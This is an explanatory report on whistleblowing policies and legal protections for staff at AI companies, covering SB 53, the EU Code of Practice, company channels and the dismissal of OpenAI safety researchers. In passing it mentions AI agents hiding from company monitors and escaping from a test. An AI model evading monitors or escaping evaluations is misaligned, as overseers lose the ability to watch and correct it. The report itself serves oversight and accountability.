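Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the February 2026 version, the process starts only when an employee files a report, not when she mentions a possible breach informally. This lets her ask a quick question without accusing anybody, but she might believe that she has already reported the problem. The person she talks to can prevent this by telling her how to file a report.

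By default, an employee's report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer knows the safety policy better than almost anyone, but may have approved the release the employee is worried about.

Staff can report to someone other than the officer. In version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic promises that the options will include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. These reports previously went to Anthropic's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit project that supports insiders at AI companies. A board member is a better choice because the president and the officer work together as executives.

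The engineer would not have to show that anyone skipped the evaluation on purpose, because Anthropic uses one process for all suspected noncompliance with its safety policy. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any noncompliance it confirms and document its findings. The policy sets no specific deadlines for these steps.

The board gets an update every quarter on all reports of possible noncompliance, including those Anthropic could not confirm. Unconfirmed reports are valuable because three about the same team may reveal a problem that none of them proved alone. But a quarter is a long time to wait for an urgent report. If the last update was in late February, the board might not hear about the engineer's report until late May. Anthropic tells the board sooner if it confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, and it may then also inform the public.

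The process covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee who reports a missing evaluation has to connect it to a promise in that policy. This has become harder since Anthropic dropped its fixed interval for evaluations. Her best argument might be that a Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers. Many colleagues could notice the same gap, because Anthropic shares the complete reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance.

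Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. The company handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI reviewed the noncompliance policy in December 2025.

Under OpenAI's policy, this engineer risks ending up on the reporting route that doesn't include an investigation. Anthropic promises her an investigation, but she has to file formally and may have to send her concern to someone other than the default recipient.

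In 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had a new whistleblower policy. This was probably the January version, which OpenAI's website still listed as current in July. Anthropic's rules on who receives concerns and on board updates come from the version of its safety policy that took effect on 8 July 2026.

### What California and the EU Code add

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may use it to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53.

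The developer must tell the person who made a report every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

The engineer would probably qualify if she works on risk testing. After she reports on 1 March, the company should update her around the start of April and then monthly until the case closes. OpenAI could not avoid this duty by classifying her report as a safety concern, since a company's own categories don't change the law. The duty is also hard to reconcile with a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation.

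AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with the law in AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It found that the policy had the main structures the law requires, including an anonymous channel, but did not mention several specific duties:

- monthly updates throughout an investigation
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- notices telling employees about their rights under the law
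- a separate process for accusations against senior leaders

AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee who has read only the policy would not know to expect them, or to complain if an update didn't arrive. AIWI also praises OpenAI for opening its anonymous line to all staff, a wider group than the law protects.

The EU's Code of Practice is less specific about procedure. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of such a culture include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys showing that staff know the reporting channels and feel comfortable using them. Other examples are that the company acts on reports and reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year.

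These are signs of a good culture, and a company could point to others instead. The Code does not set a deadline for answering a report. The anonymous surveys it suggests are still useful, because if nobody has used a channel all year, the company may have had no problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. The retailer tests a silent refund alarm for the same reason.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

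Much less is public about the channels at these three companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed companies in late 2025 about who could report concerns, what they could report, and what would happen next. Google DeepMind and xAI responded, and the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives companies' own answers.

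| | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is public | Google's code of conduct, but not several internal policies | Nothing |
| Does the policy cover breaches of the company's safety framework? | Yes | Not explicitly; it names only violations of law |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical measures to protect identity | Yes, with no technical measures specified |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30, outcome within 90 | None |
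| If the company misses a deadline | The reporter may go to the company's leaders, the board or a regulator | No rule |

Based on these answers, Google DeepMind would give the engineer clearer deadlines than OpenAI or Anthropic. She would get an acknowledgement by 8 March, an update by 31 March and an outcome by 30 May. If the company missed a deadline, she would know where to go next. But outsiders can't read the internal policies to confirm this, and a company has reason to describe its procedures favourably.

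Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress, but AIWI does not count the policy as published because the code of conduct leaves out most of the procedure. Google's reporting system ranked in the bottom three in a comparison of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*.

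At xAI, the engineer's report might not qualify unless skipping the evaluation broke the law. Whether xAI has to consider her report at all could therefore depend on the same legal argument that would help her at OpenAI. She could take the report to her manager, human resources or the legal department, which all answer to management, or go directly to an authority.

Meta did not answer the 2025 survey but took part in the next one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) described the quality scores of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

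### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) rated eight companies on 29 items, each worth up to 10 points. The items fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the five group scores.

| Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
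| Protection of reporters | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Alibaba scored 0.5 overall, while DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The companies did best at receiving reports and worst at handling them. The top four all got full marks for two-way anonymous reporting, but no company got any points for acknowledging a report within seven days, letting the reporter appeal, training staff, or measuring whether the system worked. Staff at those four companies could therefore send a report safely enough, but had little assurance about what would happen to it.

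The three leaders have nearly equal totals for different reasons. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy easy to read, but 3 for the range of people it protects, because the policy left out groups such as former employees. Anthropic scored 0 for readability and 10 for the range of people protected. Meta got full marks for using an outside service to receive reports, while Anthropic and Google scored 0 on that item.

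The scores are less reliable where the institute had to depend on what companies told it. Google said it acknowledges reports within seven days, yet scored zero on that item. Anthropic, whose policy was also unpublished, scored 10 for the range of people it said it protected. The institute may have had reasons for treating the answers differently, but they are not apparent from the scores.

The scores also predate OpenAI's January policy. If OpenAI now got full marks for quick acknowledgement and for feedback within three months, its overall score would rise from 4.8 to 5.6. That would be generous, because both promises apply only to misconduct. Full marks for accessibility would raise Anthropic's score by about a quarter of a point, although it has published only part of its rules.

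The institute's 2026 index grades each company's overall governance. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades also depend on factors such as corporate structure, so they can't show whether a company's reporting channel has improved.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations signed its appeal. It sorts companies by how much they disclose.

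| Level | What the company makes public |
|---|---|
| 0 | That it has a policy, with contact details and a general promise not to retaliate |
| 1 | The policy itself, including who may report, what counts, how it investigates and by when |
| 2 | Results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation |

OpenAI was the only company at level 1 when the campaign began, having published a three-page policy in October 2024. Anthropic published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. In January 2026, AIWI still counted Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their policies, and no company had reached level 2.

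AIWI argues that a company loses nothing by publishing its reporting policy, because the policy describes procedures and legal rights and contains no trade secrets. The semiconductor equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs. Publication also lets employees read the rules without revealing their interest. AIWI cites a former insider at an AI company who said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. Staff who know this may avoid learning the rules.

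Publishing a policy doesn't by itself make a reporting channel safe, as AIWI acknowledges. Volkswagen published its policy only after misconduct had come to light. Even under a well-written policy, a manager can quietly give worse projects to someone who reports a concern. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and probably wants more protection than companies offer, but readers can check most of its criticisms against the published policies.

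OpenAI discussed AIWI's assessment of its 2024 policy and said it had already begun a revision. The new 13-page version addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least partly, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. It gave the Compliance team a central role, which reduced the legal department's control, and added deadlines for misconduct cases. Because the revision was already under way, the changes don't show how much the campaign influenced OpenAI.

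AIWI's remaining criticisms of OpenAI concern what happens when a reporter and the company disagree. She has no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also doesn't explain how independent the Compliance team is from executives, lawyers and human resources. It promises to ask for a reporter's consent before sharing her identity more widely only in its appendix for the European Union.

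Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to publish more soon, and did so within weeks. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to monitor its reporting system through internal and external reviews, which no other frontier developer had publicly made. AIWI still wanted to know how the policy fits with Anthropic's unpublished policies and how far it protects research partners and contractors.

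Another company was less receptive. The Information reported that it sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, but did not name the company.

### A channel for a small company

A small company can't copy OpenAI's Compliance team, but it can write down the same decisions on one page. If the furniture retailer has no compliance department, its rules might look like this.

| Question | The retailer's rule |
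|---|---|
| Who may report? | Anyone who works or has worked on the assistant, including contractors |
| What counts? | A reasonable belief that the assistant may harm or cheat customers, or that someone skipped a test or misreported a result |
| Who receives reports? | The head of purchasing, who has no part in the assistant, or an ombudsperson from outside the company; the reporter chooses |
| Who must stay out of the case? | Anyone the report accuses, and anyone who works for them |
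| What happens first? | The recipient replies within 2 working days and decides whether to delay a launch or switch something off |
| Who investigates? | Someone from another team, with an outside tester if necessary |
| What does the reporter hear? | News every month, and a result with reasons within 90 days |
| What if she disagrees? | She may appeal once to the chair of the board |
| What do the directors see? | A short list of all reports every quarter, including rejected ones |

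Many European companies already have to meet similar deadlines. Employers in the EU with 50 or more workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

Deciding early whether to delay a launch is more important than meeting the other deadlines. The person who receives the concern can make this decision before she knows who is right, because a short delay usually does far less harm than a faulty launch. She needs the authority to order a delay, or at least a way to reach someone with that authority the same day.

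The tester could use this channel to report that her manager removed the messages about a death in the family. The recipient would ask for the old and new sets of messages, without having to decide whether the report describes misconduct or a difference of opinion. A colleague from another team would run the removed messages on a test copy of the assistant. He would also search the logs for similar conversations, to check the manager's claim that the messages are unrealistic. This might take a day and would settle most of the dispute. If the assistant grants wrongful refunds and real customers do tell such stories, the messages go back into the set. The company can ask later why the manager removed them.

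Anonymity is hard to provide in a small company. The retailer could use free software such as GlobaLeaks to receive anonymous reports, but if only three people test the assistant, the manager can probably guess who wrote a report. The ombudsperson can help by collecting concerns from several people and passing them on together. She should not be the retailer's lawyer, who normally has to act in the company's interest. Her contract should state that she may withhold a reporter's name from the company unless the law requires her to disclose it.

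The retailer can test the channel the same way it tests its refund alarm. Twice a year, the chair of the board could submit an invented report and see how long the reply takes, whether the report reaches the right person, and whether anyone tries to find out who sent it.

In a company of five people, everyone may be involved in the matter a report raises. Two such companies that do not compete with each other could agree to receive each other's reports under a confidentiality agreement. The outside recipient would know little about the system at first, but could still make sure that someone answers the report and that the founders see it in writing.

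## Retaliation, confidentiality and reporting outside the company

A reporting channel is of little use if staff expect to be punished for using it. Many AI companies therefore promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. Retaliation can mean dismissal, but also a poor appraisal, a dull project or a bad reference.

### Why a promise is hard to rely on

Suppose the furniture retailer's tester reports in March that her manager removed the messages about a death in the family. In May the retailer dismisses her for missing deadlines, and she has missed some. To decide whether this was retaliation, a court has to ask what the retailer would have done if she had not made the report. Even the managers may not know how much their annoyance at the report influenced them.

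The most useful evidence is how the retailer treated other employees. If four of them missed as many deadlines as she did and kept their jobs, its explanation looks weak. But the retailer holds their appraisals and the managers' messages, and the tester loses access to her own email on the day she leaves. She can usually demand documents only after bringing a case. If she signed an arbitration agreement when she was hired, a private arbitrator may hear the case instead of a court.

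Staff at the leading laboratories also have a lot of money at stake. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares. Shares usually vest over several years, so an employee who leaves early loses any that have not yet vested.

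Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year in salary and receives another $250,000 in shares each year for four years. If her employer dismisses her after the first year and she needs six months to find a job with the same salary, she loses $150,000 in pay and $750,000 in unvested shares. Some laws award double back pay, but Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have not settled whether this includes unvested shares. If it covers only salary, she gets $300,000, a third of what she lost. Shares from a new employer might make up some of the difference.

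Many engineers also work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. After a dismissal, someone with an H-1B visa, the most common kind, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. If she wins a retaliation case two years later, she may already have had to leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that people who refused would lose all their shares in the company. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he added that the agreement barred them from telling anyone they had signed it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee stayed silent because of the agreement or because they had no complaints.

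Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. After press reports that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

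In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

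The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that companies may protect their trade secrets.

### What companies have promised since

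In October 2024, Anthropic added to its safety policy a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing the clauses themselves.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Kodama and Chen quote the Code's broad definition of retaliation, which includes legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile working environment as well as dismissal.

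The non-disparagement agreement that Meta enforced was with a former employee who had written a critical book.

The reforms that followed Kokotajlo's refusal dealt with promises about exit agreements, which are fairly easy to check because anyone who leaves can read the papers. It is much harder to check a company's promise about why it will or won't dismiss someone.

### Who the law protects

Legal protection depends on who makes a report, what it is about and who receives it.

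| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another such employee with authority to investigate |
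| California's general law | All employees | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in some cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed, US) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger that the company has not dealt with properly | A manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress |

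Suppose the engineer who noticed the missing cyberattack evaluation works in California. If she has reasonable cause to believe that her company broke its own safety framework, she is protected, whatever her role, when she tells her manager or the Attorney General. Neither Californian law protects her if she tells a journalist or METR.

If the framework did not require the evaluation but she thinks the model is dangerous without it, SB 53 protects her only when her job involves managing such risks and the danger is catastrophic. The threshold, as in New York's RAISE Act, is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer in another department would have no protection under either law, and contractors generally have none whether or not the framework required the evaluation.

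New York's general law is broader. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and it covers contractors.

LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the Californian law lets an employee use the anonymous internal channel if she honestly believes there is a danger, but protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but weakly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if her employer identified and dismissed her. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the employer from trying to identify her.

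The European Union's protections for people who report breaches of the AI Act were due to begin in August 2026. The Whistleblower Directive lets them go directly to an authority. They may go public if the authority fails to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

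In November 2025, several months before these protections were due, the AI Office opened an anonymous, two-way online reporting tool. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but Kodama and Chen explain that the Directive protects employees whose contracts come under EU law. She would have to rely mainly on her employer's promise under the Code.

### The dispute over SB 53's scope

An earlier draft of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote, and limited the new protections to employees in critical safety roles.

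In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that this leaves out consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly concern critical incidents. She also finds the 50-person threshold far too high and hard to prove. LawAI notes that the threshold would apparently exclude a danger to 49 people, and that other states protect workers who report a danger to just one person.

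The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so a covered employee can report it before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it writes that an employee generally has protection only after harm has occurred. The general law also lets all employees report that a developer has broken its safety framework or made a false statement about it. The most serious gap is for contractors and staff outside the safety team who notice dangers that break no law.

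State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it a "light touch" bill that balanced safety against innovation. When the San Francisco Public Press asked him about the late changes, he said he couldn't recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the changes by saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations. He also thought that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly.

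LawAI sees one advantage in the narrow definition, because safety staff are likely to make well-informed reports. However, the fear about trade secrets is a weak reason for excluding everyone else, because SB 53 protects only reports made to the authorities or within the company. The state's public records law does not apply to staff reports, and officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to another part of government. Unfounded reports would still take up companies' time, and a government office can leak information, but neither problem depends much on the job title of the person making the report.

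### The proposed federal law

No federal law specifically protects staff who report AI risks. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. PolicySoup, which tracks bills in Congress, still listed it in committee in July 2026, with no hearings or other activity.

In June 2026, two of its supporters, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

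The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House draft from Obernolte's office, would override state AI laws and also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Such a law could give employees federal protection but narrow what they can report, because a developer can't violate a state rule that no longer applies.

Gitau and colleagues support Grassley's bill but would delete one condition. As introduced, the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. An employee would therefore have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence.

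They also want to cover outside evaluators. A METR researcher who finds that a laboratory has misreported her results works for METR, so the bill would not treat her as the laboratory's employee. The laboratory couldn't dismiss her, but it could end her access or put pressure on METR. American law already protects employees of government contractors in a comparable position.

Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, helped write LawAI's analysis of SB 53 and both of these assessments of the federal bill, so the three publications are not three independent opinions. Luskin reaches similar conclusions separately.

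### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and Balesni and Korbak had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for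 raising concerns."

The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They gave these accounts of their own cases:

| | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research | The way he communicated with METR; he received no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
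| Balesni | An agreement between companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Proposals to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up | She accessed an executive's email | She still had access from earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it |

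Koch and his co-authors add that Wang said she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they wrote that the company's statements had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would.

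The public still lacks most of the facts needed to choose between these accounts:

- what information the researchers shared, and with whom
- which rules OpenAI thinks each of them broke, and when
- whether their managers had approved the contacts
- how OpenAI has treated other employees who broke the same rules

Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker, so OpenAI may have had a serious reason to act. But evaluators need to understand the infrastructure to find out how agents escaped from a test. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

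Employers often say little about dismissals to protect privacy or prepare for a lawsuit, so OpenAI's lack of detail does not prove that it is hiding a bad reason. The researchers have an interest in defending their reputations, and they may not know everything the investigation found. Wang and OpenAI disagree mainly about how serious the email incident was, while Korbak and Balesni deny doing anything outside their jobs.

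Both explanations could be partly true. An employee may break a real rule and receive a harsher punishment because she has annoyed her managers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has described something similar. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason for his dismissal was a document he had shared with outside researchers. By his account, the company told him in a private conversation that he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about OpenAI's security.

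It is doubtful that the three people OpenAI dismissed were whistleblowers in the legal sense, although Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI quoted by Nolan, says existing law protects Californian employees when they report to the government or within their company, but not when they give information to private organisations or the press. He thinks such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected, but adds that this does not settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

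The researchers might have a claim if they had also reported a suspected violation inside OpenAI and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. California's general law also forbids employers from retaliating against people they expect to go to the authorities. The published accounts mention contact with evaluators and general outspokenness, which are harder to fit under either rule.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that a few weeks earlier she had raised concerns about child safety and objected to the launch of a product that would have allowed erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. The company denied any connection with her objections. The timing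 is somewhat suspicious, but an employer can also discover real misconduct soon after someone raises a concern.

### Secrecy as a safeguard and as a cover

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A leak can help thieves steal a model's weights, and a description of an unfixed vulnerability can help an attacker. An employee who shares a document with a trusted friend can't control where it goes next. She may also be unable to tell which details are dangerous, especially outside her own field.

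The EU Code requires companies to protect their models against insiders as well as outside attackers. It also requires them not to retaliate against staff who take evidence to the authorities. These duties can conflict. For example, software that raises an alarm when an engineer copies hundreds of internal documents can't distinguish theft from collecting evidence for a regulator.

The same secrecy can hide hazards, because the company decides what counts as confidential and can apply the label to an embarrassing test result as easily as to a password. OpenAI's delay in disclosing the German wiki incident shows how long the public may wait if it depends on the company to report problems. Outside researchers found that incident, but they have no comparable way to discover that a laboratory has skipped an evaluation or is using a weak safeguard.

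A careful report can often describe a hazard without giving anyone the means to exploit it.

| Concern | What the recipient needs first | What can usually stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a required evaluation | The model, the release date and the rule | The test questions |
| Agents can hide from the company's monitors | That this is possible, and what the agents have access to | The exact setting that hides them |
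| The weights are poorly protected | Which protection is missing | Server addresses and passwords |

This works less well when the company disputes the report, because an investigator may then need the secret details to tell who is right. So the best recipient is usually one that can keep those details safe and has the authority to demand more.

The case for going public is strongest when the recipient of a report has failed to act or the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure in these situations, and also when an employee reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. The protection would not cover classified information. The reasonable belief condition would be the hardest to apply, since many employees distrust official channels without having tried them.

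### Making it safer to report

A company can name outside recipients in advance and say what staff may tell them. For example, OpenAI could give the employee who deals with METR a written list of permitted subjects. The list would prevent some honest mistakes, and both he and the company could check later whether he had kept to it. For anything not on the list, he could ask a named person and get an answer within a day.

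Staff who report to a government agency get more legal protection, but the agency may be able to do little with the report. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear power to intervene if a danger doesn't involve breaking the law. State agencies also need technical experts to judge whether a report is plausible.

Because the employer controls the evidence, some laws shift the burden of proof to it. SB 53 does this, according to the text on FindLaw, and so does California's general law. The employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate reasons.

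Suppose a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. If she had to prove that her report made the difference, she would lose. But if the company has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, 60 per cent is probably not enough. The standard has no official number, but if it means about 75 per cent, the company loses. This burden also gives the company a strong reason to produce its records, since a gap in them counts against it.

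The rule doesn't help employees whose disclosures the law doesn't protect, such as one who went only to METR. An employee it does cover must still first link the employer's action to her report. Gitau and colleagues would make that easier by presuming retaliation if the employer acts against her within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. California already has such a presumption for some complaints. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could exploit it by making a hasty report, though a company with good records should be able to answer her claim.

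Court orders that take effect before the final judgment may matter more to someone with unvested shares or a visa. SB 53 lets a court issue such an order if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the rules. The court must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from using their rights. The developer can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

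Penalties are currently too small to deter a large laboratory. LawAI puts the maximum state fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, although the employee can also sue for damages. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. They would also explicitly include shares in back pay.

Kodama and Chen recommend seeing a lawyer before using even an internal channel, and say that many whistleblowing lawyers offer free consultations. The company's own lawyers can't fill this role. An outside lawyer can explain that a report to the Attorney General is protected, but the same report to an evaluator may not be, and can advise on which documents an employee may keep. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected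 violation of law.

Insiders who need technical rather than legal advice, such as an engineer unsure whether a model is dangerous, can use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI. It lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. An expert who doesn't know the details can give only a general answer, but that may be enough to show whether a worry is reasonable.

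The furniture retailer could adopt a simpler safeguard. For a year after someone makes a report, nobody could dismiss her, lower her pay or give her a poor appraisal until the outside ombudsperson had compared her treatment with that of colleagues. The ombudsperson would need access to staff records and the right to take objections to the chair of the board. The retailer could still dismiss someone who really had missed her deadlines, but it would have to examine its reasons first.

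## Whether staff speak up and whether it helps

The furniture retailer's tester may decide to say nothing about the missing messages, even with a well-designed channel and protection from retaliation. Researchers have studied this kind of silence for decades, but mostly in hospitals, factories and offices. The evidence from AI companies is newer, and there is much less of it.

### Why people stay silent

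In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected well-led units to make fewer errors, but their records showed more. A colleague who visited the units without knowing the results found that nurses discussed mistakes openly in some and hid them in others for fear of blame. The well-led units probably hadn't made more errors but had reported more of them. But the sample was tiny, and nobody knew the true number of errors.

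Edmondson used the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without punishment or embarrassment. Her 1999 study of 51 teams at an office furniture maker relied mainly on questionnaires. Teams that felt safer sought more feedback and talked more about errors, and people outside the teams rated their work more highly. Her questionnaire measured beliefs within a team, not whether anyone had reported a serious danger to the company or how the company responded.

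In a purely theoretical paper in 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can spread through a whole organisation because managers who dislike bad news discourage it, and employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In 2003 they and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85 per cent of whom recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some also thought that nothing would change.

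A promise not to retaliate may reassure staff who fear for their jobs, but it won't persuade those who expect their reports to be ignored. Staff in the second group need to see that earlier reports led to action.

Companies can easily underestimate how often employees keep concerns to themselves. HRreview's *Workers 'staying silent' over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* reports a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in which 90 per cent of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. Asking employees directly helps only partly. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) examines 44 sessions at a consulting firm in which employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably and then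 described a substantial concern about it. A company that checks its reporting culture only with tick-box surveys could miss these concerns.

### What company hotlines show

In the largest study of internal reporting, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Their data came from NAVEX, which runs the companies' hotlines. About 55 per cent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16 per cent business integrity, 12 per cent the misuse of company property, and 8 per cent workplace safety. Less than 1 per cent concerned accounting, which is the reason American law requires listed companies to have internal reporting systems.

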